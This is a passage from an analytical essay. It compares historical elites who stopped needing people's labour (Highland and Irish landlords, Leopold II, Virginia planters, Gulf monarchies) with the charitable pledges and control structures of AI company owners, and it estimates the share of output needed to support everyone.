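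Landlords evicted about 100,000 farm families during the famine, according to University College Cork's *The Great Irish Famine*. The police only began to count evictions in 1849, so any such figure is an estimate. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, describes another wave of evictions after that year, when a new court began selling the estates of indebted landlords. For example, clearing 440 people from Lord Gort's estate in Galway made it more attractive to buyers.

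Neighbouring landlords in County Mayo behaved very differently. Lord Lucan removed about 2,000 people from a single parish. George Henry Moore won £17,000 on a horse race in 1846, used part of it to help his tenants, and didn't evict them. Lord Sligo first borrowed money for relief, but by 1848 he was evicting tenants and wrote that he was "under the necessity of ejecting or being ejected".

Sligo's excuse was partly true. Landlords' rents fell by as much as a third, and many estates were already deep in debt. But Ó Gráda also finds that landlords later gained more than they lost from the smaller population, because grazing land became relatively more valuable and the remaining tenants paid more promptly. A landlord who could survive the bad years therefore had a good financial reason to clear tenants off the land.

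Elizabeth Grant, a diarist who grew up on a Highland estate and became a landlord in Wicklow, thought the Scots had done better. She noted that Highland landlords organised much of the relief, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Memoirs shed light on Irish famine*. She may have been partial to her own people, and the Scots had a much easier task, since at most 200,000 people were at risk in the Highlands, while about three million in Ireland lived almost entirely on potatoes.

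### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II, king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, also ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. The state belonged to him personally and not to Belgium. He answered to no one there, although his ministers in Belgium answered to parliament. He presented his Congo project to Belgians and foreigners as humanitarian. At a conference in Brussels in 1876, he spoke of bringing civilisation to central Africa, and he later promised to suppress the slave trade there.

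The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith compare Leopold's two governments in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) and argue that how a ruler treats people depends mostly on how many supporters he needs to stay in power. In Belgium that number was growing. An 1893 reform increased the electorate from about 137,000 to nearly 1.4 million. During Leopold's reign, Belgium also banned factory work for children under 12 and made employers compensate injured workers.

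In the Congo, Leopold needed only soldiers, officials and company agents, and he could pay them from the sale of ivory and rubber. These men forced villagers to collect rubber by taking hostages, burning houses and killing or mutilating people who collected too little. Rubber exports rose from about 100 tons in 1890 to about 6,000 in 1901. Nobody had taken a census, and estimates of the fall in population, mostly from disease and hunger, range from roughly one million to ten million people. Leopold spent part of the profits on monuments and parks in Belgium.

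It's hard to know how much of this contrast was due to unchecked power. Racism may also explain it, since Leopold, like most Europeans of his time, thought Africans inferior. In the French colony next door, companies also took hostages to obtain rubber. France was a democracy at home, but its African subjects had no vote, so the French example fits both explanations. Later events fit Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory better. Abuses declined after Belgium's parliament took over the Congo in 1908, even though Belgians were still racist. Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, also looted the country when he ruled it without effective opposition from 1965 to 1997.

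Distance may have mattered too. Leopold never visited the Congo and knew it mainly through accounts and reports, much like the dictators in laboratory games who chose not to look at the other player's payoff. But he could hardly claim ignorance after missionaries and the British consul Roger Casement published detailed evidence of the atrocities, and he responded by paying for favourable press coverage.

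Belgium's social reforms are also poor evidence that Leopold cared about Belgian workers, because Parliament passed them. He may have been as indifferent to them as he was to the Congolese, but unable to treat Belgians the same way. Nobody else was both king of Belgium and absolute ruler of the Congo, so we can't check how a kinder man would have behaved.

Leopold's case also differs from the AI question in that he badly needed Congolese labour, which the villagers could not safely withhold. An owner with machines would have no use for forced labour, so neglect would be a more likely danger than this kind of cruelty.

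### Virginia planters after 1782

Before 1782, a Virginia slave owner needed the approval of the governor and his council to free a slave, so a planter who disliked slavery could blame the law for his inaction. A law passed that year removed this excuse by letting owners free people by deed or will, a practice known as manumission. An owner who did so had to support any freed people who were too young, too old or too ill to work, and he lost what was often his most valuable property.

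Virginia's free Black population grew from perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 in 1782 to 20,000 by 1800. Even if all of that growth came from manumission, owners would have freed only about 18,000 people, or roughly 5% of those they could have. The true share was lower, because free families also had children. During the 1790s alone, the enslaved population grew by more than 50,000.

Many of Virginia's leaders had condemned slavery. Patrick Henry admitted in 1773 that he kept slaves because living without them would be inconvenient, and added, "I will not, I cannot justify it." He still owned dozens of people when he died in 1799. Thomas Jefferson, who called slavery a moral evil throughout his career, freed two people in his lifetime and five in his will. George Washington left instructions to free the 123 people he owned, but only after his wife's death, so neither he nor she would have to manage without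 their labour.

In *Race and Liberty in the New Nation* (2006), the historian Eva Sheppard Wolf used manumission deeds to study why owners freed enslaved people. Religious and revolutionary principles were prominent reasons in the early years. Later, owners more often freed one favoured person or let someone buy their own freedom, which could reward obedience without threatening slavery. The number of people freed therefore exaggerates how many owners acted on principle.

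Religious groups had some influence over their members. Virginia's Quakers freed most of the people they held, but their meetings expelled members who refused. American Methodists adopted a rule in 1784 that required members to free their slaves, then suspended it within months when southern members objected. Robert Carter III was under no such pressure from his neighbours, who wanted him to stop freeing people. To make his promise hard to break, he set out a schedule in his deed for freeing people over many years, and he put an agent in charge when he moved to Baltimore. The agent went on freeing people after Carter died in 1804, despite objections from Carter's heirs.

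Debt and fear may also explain why so few planters followed him. The law protected creditors, so an indebted planter could not simply free people who served as security for his loans. Many white Virginians feared a large free Black population. In 1806 the state ordered newly freed people to leave within a year, which forced some to choose between freedom and their families.

The need for labour fell on some Virginia estates as planters switched from tobacco to wheat. Washington complained in 1799 that he had far more workers than he could use, but he refused to sell them because he objected to the trade in people. Many other owners hired out or sold the people they no longer needed. An enslaved person still had a market price even when the owner had no work for them, so these cases don't show how planters would have treated people with no economic value.

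### Oil monarchies and their citizens

The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the best evidence that rulers may provide for people they don't need. Before oil, Gulf rulers relied on taxes from pearling and trade, and merchants who thought the taxes too high could sail to another port. Oil income ended that dependence in the mid-twentieth century, and the rulers then began to spend far more on their citizens than they ever had.

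In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb classes Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as extreme rentier states, meaning they have very high oil or gas income per citizen. Most employed citizens work for the government, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Citizens pay no income tax and receive free schooling, free health care and help with housing.

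Migrant workers get much less from the same governments. About nine in ten people in Qatar are foreigners. In 2021, after years of criticism over its preparations for the football World Cup, Qatar set a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and housing. The economy depends much more on the migrants than on the citizens, so need can't explain why the citizens get more. But employers can easily replace a migrant, and the government can deport those who cause trouble.

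Oil income lets rulers be generous to their citizens or ignore them, and some oil-rich rulers give their citizens very little. One example is Equatorial Guinea, whose poor record on infant mortality was described at the start. Human Rights Watch reported in *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017) that its government had spent only 2% to 3% of its budget on health and on education in the years with available figures.

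Fear of revolt explains some of the Gulf rulers' generosity. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending, and Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, roughly $3,500. Qatar had seen almost no unrest, but it still raised civil servants' basic pay by 60% that September. Its rulers may have acted out of caution, pride or real concern for their citizens.

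Rulers' wish for legitimacy may explain more. Herb traces Kuwait's unusually strong parliament to the threat from Iraq, which claimed the country in 1961. The ruling family wanted its citizens to have a reason to defend Kuwait's independence. Rulers in this position need their citizens to recognise their rule as rightful, even though they don't need them to work.

Kuwait has about 100,000 stateless residents, known as Bidoon, who receive far less than citizens do. Many of their families have lived there for generations, and they speak the same language as citizens and share much of their culture. If the rulers acted mainly out of concern for people in need, we would expect them to help the Bidoon more. The rulers may care sincerely about citizens, but that concern seems to depend heavily on legal status.

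A government can also change who counts as a citizen. In May 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended parliament for up to four years, and the government has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people. A government that does this can keep its promises to citizens while providing for fewer people. Any plan to guarantee everyone a share of AI's output would face the same risk if the owners could decide who was included.

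### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Professed duty | What changed | What most owners did | Who acted otherwise | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Highlands | Secure land for clansmen | Soldiers and kelp workers lost their value | Moved tenants to the coast, then off the estate | A small minority, several of whom lost their fortunes | Population growth, debt and new owners |
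| Ireland | Duties that came with property | Tenants could no longer pay, and relief cost money | Varied widely, with about 100,000 families evicted | Moore, and Sligo for a time | Landlords' own losses |
| Congo | Civilisation and an end to slave trading | One man gained unchecked power | Took forced labour by terror | Nobody held the same position | Racism and distance |
| Virginia | Liberty as a natural right | The law let owners free people | Kept, hired out or sold them | Carter, many Quakers, and Washington by will | Debt and fear of free Black people |
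| Gulf monarchies | A ruler's care for his people | Oil replaced taxes and citizens' labour | Gave more to citizens, little to migrants | Equatorial Guinea's rulers, who gave little to anyone | Fear of revolt and a wish for legitimacy |

In four of the five cases, professed duty did little to protect people once it became costly or unenforceable. Elites often kept professing the same principles. Highland landlords still talked of clan loyalty when they wanted recruits, and Virginians went on praising liberty. These cases are a reason to give little weight to what an elite says about its duties while those duties are still cheap or profitable.

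The cost of keeping a duty seems to matter a great deal. Mackenzie gave up half his potential income and Carter gave up much of his fortune, while a Gulf ruler can support his citizens and remain one of the richest people in the world. Owners of AI would probably be closer to the Gulf rulers. If so, the Highland and Virginia cases may be too pessimistic a guide, unless competition forces owners to spend everything they have to keep up with rivals.

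Being useful to the owners protected people only if they could withhold their work or leave. The Congolese, enslaved Virginians and Gulf migrants all did work that somebody badly wanted, yet they fared worse than Kuwaiti citizens, whose work the state hardly needed. The citizens had a recognised claim on the state and some ability to make trouble. Automation would remove people's power to strike, but not automatically their citizenship or their votes.

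### Counting the elites that kept their duties

These five cases are far from a random sample. Historians write more about mass evictions than about landlords who let their tenants stay, so anyone who collects famous cases will find a lot of betrayal. A fairer approach is to look for successes, meaning cases in which an elite no longer needed a population's labour or taxes and was free to stop providing for it, but kept providing for at least a generation.

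Eight countries look like plausible candidates: Bhutan and the oil monarchies of Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Oman, Bahrain and Brunei. Bhutan's king built schools and clinics and then gave up most of his power, insisting on elections in 2008 that many of his subjects didn't want.

Most of them fail at least one part of the test. Oman, Bahrain and Brunei have all faced serious uprisings, Saudi Arabia sharply increased spending when revolts broke out nearby, and Kuwait had both an elected parliament and a hostile neighbour. Bhutan's king still depended on his subjects' work, and around 1990 his government drove out about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people. That leaves Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where citizens are about a tenth of the population. Even there, the rulers have had reason to worry about rivals within their own families.

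Two of the eight candidates were partial successes, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody has made a matching list of failures. The two cases also have so much in common that they are hardly independent. The search could miss some elites that kept their duties, since a chief who ruined himself for his tenants soon stopped being part of the elite.

Individuals who honored their duties are much easier to find than whole elites that did. Moore, MacLeod and Carter honored theirs at considerable expense, while most of their peers did not. Their generosity changed little beyond their own land, because each controlled only a small part of the country's wealth. One such person among a handful of AI owners might control enough wealth to support everyone, provided the others didn't stop them.

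## What the owners of AI companies have promised and done

Several people who could end up in that position already own or run AI companies, and some have promised to give away large sums. The largest of these promises would exceed everything Warren Buffett has given so far. Most of the promises are recent, so there are few payments to judge them by. Until more payments are made, the best way to compare the promises is with the five questions for scoring a pledge: amount, deadline, legal force, recipient and control.

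### Anthropic's founders

The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, have each promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. KSL reports that the promised shares were worth $112 billion at $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Because the founders promised a percentage, the value of their pledge rises and falls with their wealth. A month earlier, it was worth just under $80 billion at the last price private investors had paid (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

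Few rich people promise so much. Among the living Americans who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 and are still billionaires, only one couple has given away at least half of their wealth. If Anthropic's founders kept their promise, each would still have about $4 billion in Anthropic stock at $83 a share. Split equally among Americans, their combined gift of $112 billion would be a one-time payment of only about $330 each.

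The pledge is much weaker on the other questions. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing and recipients open. The founders could keep their word by putting the shares into their own foundations or donor-advised funds, where the money might stay for decades.

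A lock-up agreement ties up most of the founders' shares for as long as a year after the offering, which is a good excuse for not having paid yet but doesn't explain why their promise isn't binding. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, while the company was still private, so that they wouldn't profit from it. Founders may have faced tighter restrictions than outside investors. American tax rules also discourage binding pledges, because a donor's foundation generally can't pay a debt the donor personally owes. Still, a founder who wanted to bind himself could probably have done so, for example through an irrevocable trust.

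### Anthropic's fund and its employees' gifts

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the value rises by half, starting at $124.50 a share. The company says it might use the fund for large charitable donations or for "direct distributions to specific populations", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company gave AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem that may need "bolder approaches".

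Direct payments are close to what people without work would need, but Anthropic hasn't said who would get them, how much, or when. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for political donations or lobbying. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* notes that any top-up is at the board's discretion. Most importantly, the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, which has moved the shares there but has yet to publish the rules that would stop it from taking them back.

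The employees' programme looks firmer. About half of Anthropic's staff take part, and the company gives three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. At the offering price, those shares were worth about $46 billion and the employees' own pledges about $20 billion. But Anthropic owes the matching shares only if the employees give theirs, and most can't until spring 2027. Many will probably use donor-advised funds, which could delay the money further.

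With the founders' promise, the total is about $248 billion, or a sixth of the company. Anthropic gave a figure of roughly 20% before the share sale. The company's announced spending is far smaller. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, $150 million to a fellowship that places young workers at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. The first $500,000 of the charity money went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other recipients. The fellowship may help the nonprofits, but it could also win customers for Anthropic.

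### OpenAI's broken cap

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. When it set up a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, it capped their profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. This promise was unusually well suited to a world in which a few companies own almost everything, because the nonprofit would have received the most if OpenAI had become enormously rich.

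OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which can legally balance profit against wider aims. In return, the nonprofit received 26% of the shares, worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also kept the power to appoint the company's board.

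Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and employees could have received $2 trillion in total under the old caps. If the company is worth V trillion dollars, the nonprofit would have had V − 2 under the old rules, or nothing if V was below 2. Under the new rules it has 0.26V. The nonprofit therefore lost by the change only if V is more than 2 ÷ 0.74, or about $2.7 trillion.

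| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $18 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse if OpenAI comes to own a large part of the economy. The foundation also has rights to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap. Selling new shares to investors would widen it by reducing the foundation's 26% stake.

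OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns after six years, before it had cost them anything. Investors had pressed for the change, and the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many competitors. The public, which would have gained the most from the cap, had no vote on the change. So even when a promise is written into a company's structure, the people who signed it can change it if they want to.

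Public officials could enforce part of the promise, and OpenAI kept that part. In December 2024, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders stopped caring about the public. With capped profits, the company might have raised less money and lost to its rivals, leaving the nonprofit with very little. Altman also had less to gain than the investors did, because his fortune comes largely from other companies. Elon Musk, an early backer, sued Altman and others, accusing them of betraying the mission for profit, but Musk owns a competing AI company.

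Anthropic has not yet had to choose between its promises and its investors in the same way, but it faces similar pressure. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company claims in its filing that it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. The same post puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is more than three times everything the company, its founders and its staff have pledged.

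### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

The OpenAI Foundation's stake and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants equaled about 0.02% of the value of those holdings, though the foundation had owned the stake for only two months. It granted $7.6 million in 2024.

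In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised to spend $25 billion without giving a deadline, and in March 2026 it promised to grant $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It seems to be keeping the second promise. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* relays press reports that by December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

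A billion dollars is 0.6% of the foundation's holdings, the same rate at which the 400 richest Americans give. If the foundation gave at the 5% rate required of private foundations, it would pay out more than $8 billion a year.

Not much of the money is for people who lack an income. The foundation's main programmes are medical research and protection against the dangers of AI. One recent round gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits in community services, the arts and local news to explore how AI could help them. The nonprofits can choose any company's technology or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), so the grants aren't simply a way to find customers. The foundation made a more relevant commitment in May, of $250 million to help workers and communities through the disruption and to test new ways of sharing AI's gains.

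| | Legally committed | Promised | Paid by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Nothing | 80% of their shares, about $112bn | No payments reported under the pledge |
| Anthropic | About $46bn in matching shares, if employees give theirs | The $70bn fund, and $400m for research, fellowships and charities | Some of the $400m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its $167bn stake must serve its charitable purpose | $25bn in grants, with no deadline | $41m in 2025, then several hundred million |

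OpenAI's promise has the stronger legal basis, since a charity already owns the shares. But the stake is weak evidence of anyone's generosity, because the nonprofit had been entitled to everything above the profit caps and accepted a quarter of the company instead. Anthropic's founders would be giving away their own money, so if they keep their promise, it will be better evidence of concern for others.

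### From basic income to computing power

Altman gave $14 million of his own money towards a $60 million experiment on supporting people with cash. The experiment paid about 1,000 lower-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave about 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Observer reports that recipients spent much of the money on essentials and had more freedom in choosing work and housing, but that cash did not solve problems such as chronic illness.

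In April 2026, Altman said he believed less strongly in a universal basic income than he once had, because fixed payments might not be enough as AI changes the labour market. He has instead suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive a share of the computing power that runs AI, which they could use, sell or give away.

If AI earned most of the world's income, a percentage of its computing power could grow in value with the economy, while $1,000 a month would not. But the machines would still be in OpenAI's data centres. People can spend cash anywhere, whereas a claim on computing power is worth something only while the company honours it and someone wants to buy it. Unless the law made the holders part-owners, they could depend more on OpenAI than people receiving government cash depend on the government.

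OpenAI's policy proposals of April 2026 would give people a firmer claim. They included a public wealth fund, taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour, and a four-day working week. The taxes would cost OpenAI real money, but only if they became law. Its support would be more convincing if it campaigned for a particular tax bill that its investors disliked.

### Musk, Zuckerberg and other owners

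Musk expects robots to make work optional and has called for the federal government to send everyone "universal HIGH INCOME" cheques. According to Axios, he argues that robots would produce so much growth that the payments wouldn't cause inflation. The government would pay for the cheques, and Musk would have to contribute only if it taxed him to fund them.

Musk's own giving is not encouraging. Fortune reported in November 2026 that he spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion foundation, and that most of what it gave in 2025 went to another Musk nonprofit. The foundation can't lawfully return the $16 billion to him, but that sum is only about 2% of his wealth. He has signed the Giving Pledge, which isn't binding.

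Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. They set up a limited liability company rather than a charity, the same form that Anthropic chose for its fund. At first they paid for work on education, housing and immigration as well as science. By the end of 2025 they had cut back most of the social programmes and made biomedical research their main cause. A free school for low-income children that Chan had co-founded in California announced that it would close in 2026. They may well believe that curing diseases does more good, but a donor can keep a promise like theirs in full and still stop paying for things that families need.

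Google is a precedent for Anthropic's fund. Before Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, said they hoped to devote about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy. They ran much of that work inside the company, which let Google combine charity with investment and lobbying. Brin has also given heavily to research on Parkinson's disease, which he has a genetic risk of developing, but he spent more than $100 million fighting California's billionaire tax.

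Jensen Huang accepted that tax, but his charitable record is hard to assess. His family foundation held $9.1 billion at the end of 2024 and made $126 million in grants that year, about two-thirds of it to a donor-advised fund. He and his wife have since bought $108 million of computing capacity from CoreWeave for universities and nonprofits. CoreWeave uses Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is a major investor in it.

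Moskovitz and Tuna have the strongest record of this group. They have given away more than $5 billion, and their foundation held about $10 billion more. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, which advises them, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell looks for the most effective charities in global health and poverty. The donors get little from these gifts except the knowledge that the money is useful, and the people they help are mostly strangers in poor countries. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, gives mainly to research on whether AI could threaten humanity. That might help everyone, but it gives little evidence of whether he would support people who had lost their jobs.

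In China, the state put more obvious pressure on technology companies. In August 2021, days after Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity", Tencent set aside 50 billion yuan, about $7.7 billion, for social causes. Alibaba promised twice as much two weeks later. Both companies now develop AI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, may be a counterexample. In 2022 his hedge fund reported that an employee calling himself "an ordinary little pig" had given 138 million yuan, about $20 million, to charity. Chinese media have suggested that the donor was Liang, which would mean he gave the money without seeking credit for it.

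### Concern, prudence and ideology

Most owners give more than one reason for what they do. Amodei wrote in a January essay that the wealthy have "an obligation to help solve this problem" (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). That obligation would still be a reason to help if the public lost its power over the rich, but his warning about a tax "designed by a mob" would no longer be one.

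Some evidence suggests that Amodei's concern predates the threat. In 2010, as a doctoral student, he wrote a post for GiveWell's blog about his donation for the previous year. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes how a former White House official recently used the post against him because it weighed the death of an adult against that of an infant. The post is a little like the account book Rockefeller kept as a clerk, except that Amodei published it. We can't tell from either document what the man who wrote it would do with billions.

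The essay also suggests that companies might be able to afford to pay human employees long after they stop being economically useful, and says Anthropic is considering options for its own staff. That bears closely on whether owners would provide for people they don't need. But Anthropic has only about 5,300 employees, and the founders may feel they owe them something as colleagues. As with citizens and migrants in the Gulf, generosity to insiders is weak evidence of how owners would treat everyone else.

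Prudence probably explains some of the timing. Anthropic announced its fund a month before the share sale, and *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) connects the fund with growing public hostility to AI. OpenAI's proposals came with a warning about the concentration of wealth and power. But people who cared about others would also have a reason to act when the danger became clearer, so timing alone can't show the motive.

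Ideology can discourage giving or direct it elsewhere, so someone might care about other people and still refuse to send them money. Fortune reported that Musk thinks MacKenzie Scott's gifts "sadly" make the world worse. Jeff Bezos has argued that doubling his taxes would not help a teacher in Queens. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that he wanted AI to give individuals more power, and contrasted this with a future in which people lived on a "dole" from its output.

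Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, has influenced several Anthropic founders and employees. Its followers often give to strangers, which is encouraging, but they also give to animal welfare and to reducing risks to future generations. If machines took most jobs, they might make the newly poor their most urgent cause, or they might decide that a dollar did more good elsewhere, such as helping malaria patients.

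### Giving up wealth and giving up control

Anthropic's founders could keep their promise in full and still control the company. They own about 9% of it after the share sale and would own about 2% after giving away 80% of their stock. Through an entity called Founder LLC, they would have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A founder can stay in Founder LLC after giving away 98% of their shares. If all seven gave away that much, they would hold the same majority of votes with about 0.2% of the company.

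Giving up wealth tests whether an owner values other people's welfare above having more money, but not whether she would let other people overrule her. Giving up control does test this, which matters more to people who would depend on AI owners, because whoever controls the company decides what its AI does, whether its fund grows and who receives the money. An owner who gives away billions but keeps control can still change her mind about the next billion. Giving up control might still constrain her if she later became less generous.

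An owner can give away shares without giving up control of the company. After Zuckerberg promised to give away his shares, Facebook proposed issuing new non-voting stock so that he could do so and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017. He still has most of the votes at Meta, as the company is now called, with less than a fifth of its shares. Page and Brin together hold about half of the votes at Google's parent company.

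There is a serious case for founder control. In its filing, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that they may make decisions that reduce the share price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors who disliked the Public Benefit Fund could not simply outvote the founders. OpenAI's cap shows what investors can demand when a company needs their money. Control by seven people is also safer than control by one, since at least four must agree.

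But this argument relies on the founders staying as they are, and the leadership experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt this. The founders also wrote, or at least approved, the description of themselves.

Anthropic has a second body that could check its founders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic says it created the trust because company law otherwise pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. However, thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them, with the trust taking over only once enough founders have left.

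A foundation controls OpenAI, rather than founders with special shares. That is better in principle, but Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company it is supposed to oversee. When the foundation has to choose between its mission and the company's profits, some of the same people will represent both.

### What to look for by 2030

The founders' lock-up ends by November 2027 at the latest, leaving them about three years to give before the end of 2030. Past donors were often slow. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Spending tens of billions well is also difficult, so a founder who has paid out half of his pledge by 2030 will have made good progress.

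| Promise | Would count in its favour | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Most of the promised shares are beyond their power to take back, and working charities have received a good part | They still hold the shares, or have parked them in funds they direct |
| Anthropic's fund | Outsiders can enforce its rules, and it pays out at least 5% a year, or $3.5bn at the offering price | Anthropic takes shares back, or spends the money mainly on promoting its products |
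| OpenAI Foundation's $25bn | It pays about $6bn a year from 2027 to 2030 | It stays near $1bn a year, or gives up more of its stake or control |
| Altman's computing power | People get a legal share that OpenAI can't cancel | People get free use that OpenAI can withdraw |
| Musk's high income | He backs a tax on fortunes like his to pay for it | He opposes every tax that could pay for it |
| Zuckerberg and Chan's 99% | Giving rises well above the growth in their wealth | Their fortune keeps growing faster than they give |

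We would learn more from broken promises than from kept ones. In 2030, the owners of AI companies will probably still want to keep their employees, fear voters and care about their reputations, so a founder who pays might be doing so for any of these reasons. A founder who breaks a promise to pay despite these pressures is unlikely to be more generous without them.

Gifts would be better evidence of concern if they continued after the pressure eased, for example once public anger had faded or a campaign for higher taxes had failed. Gifts that continued after a fall in the share price would also be informative, because giving away 80% of a smaller fortune would leave a founder with less to live on. If Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation blocked a profitable decision and the company's leaders accepted it, that would be better evidence of control than any wording in a prospectus.

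## How to turn the evidence into an estimate

Owners of AI could break most of their promises and still keep everyone else comfortable, if AI made the world rich enough. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended this idea in several essays, arguing that owners wouldn't have to care much about other people because a tiny share of an enormous output would be plenty for everyone.

The share of output that people would need is

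s = N × c / Y

where N is the number of people, c is what it costs to keep one person comfortable for a year, and Y is the world's yearly output. For 8 billion people at $15,000 each, or $60,000 for a family of four, the bill comes to $120 trillion a year.

That is roughly the world's annual output, which was about $118 trillion in 2025 according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a similar figure for 2025 and projects $126 trillion for 2026, or $223 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. If $15,000 means what that sum buys in the United States, the adjusted figure is the right one, and the bill falls to 54% of output. The table uses a round $120 trillion, so it may make the burden look almost twice as heavy as it is.

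| World output | Share needed at $15,000 a person | Share needed at $60,000 a person |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 100% | 400% |
| 10 times larger | 10% | 40% |
| 100 times larger | 1% | 4% |
| 1,000 times larger | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The last column allows for a rise in the cost of living. AI may make medicine and clothes cheaper, but it can't make more land, and owners who want land and energy for their machines could bid up the price of both.

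All of this depends on much faster growth than economists now forecast. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At that rate, output would take about 75 years to grow tenfold and 150 years to grow a hundredfold. At 30% a year, it would take about 9 and 18 years. People could lose their jobs well before then, and when output had only doubled, the bill would still be half of it. In *Open Thread 415* (2026), Alexander acknowledges that workers in the first industries affected may have "a very bad time" before the growth arrives.

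### Turning a share of wealth into a share of output

Altrata estimates that American billionaires gave or pledged 3.25% of their wealth over ten years. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1% of output that people would need every year from an economy 100 times larger, because it is a share of wealth and covers a decade.

Altrata's figure works out to about 0.3% of wealth a year. If a fortune earns 5% a year, its owner gives away about 6.5% of those earnings. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gets a similar result for billionaires worldwide. It estimates that their $16 trillion could earn $800 billion a year, while they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that. The latest giving rate of the 400 richest Americans, 0.6% of wealth, would be 12% of a 5% return.

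If a few owners received all the world's output as the return on their property and gave away 6.5% of it, their giving would cover everyone once output was about 15 times today's. But only part of what billionaires give reaches people in need. If that part were a quarter, people in need would get 1.6% of output, and output would have to be about 60 times today's to cover everyone.

Faster growth could also lower the share of their returns that owners give. Someone who gives away 0.3% of her wealth each year gives 6.5% of a 5% return but only about 1% of a 30% return. If a quarter of that 1% reached people in need, output would have to be almost 400 times today's. So growth wouldn't help as much as the first table suggests unless owners gave more as their returns rose.

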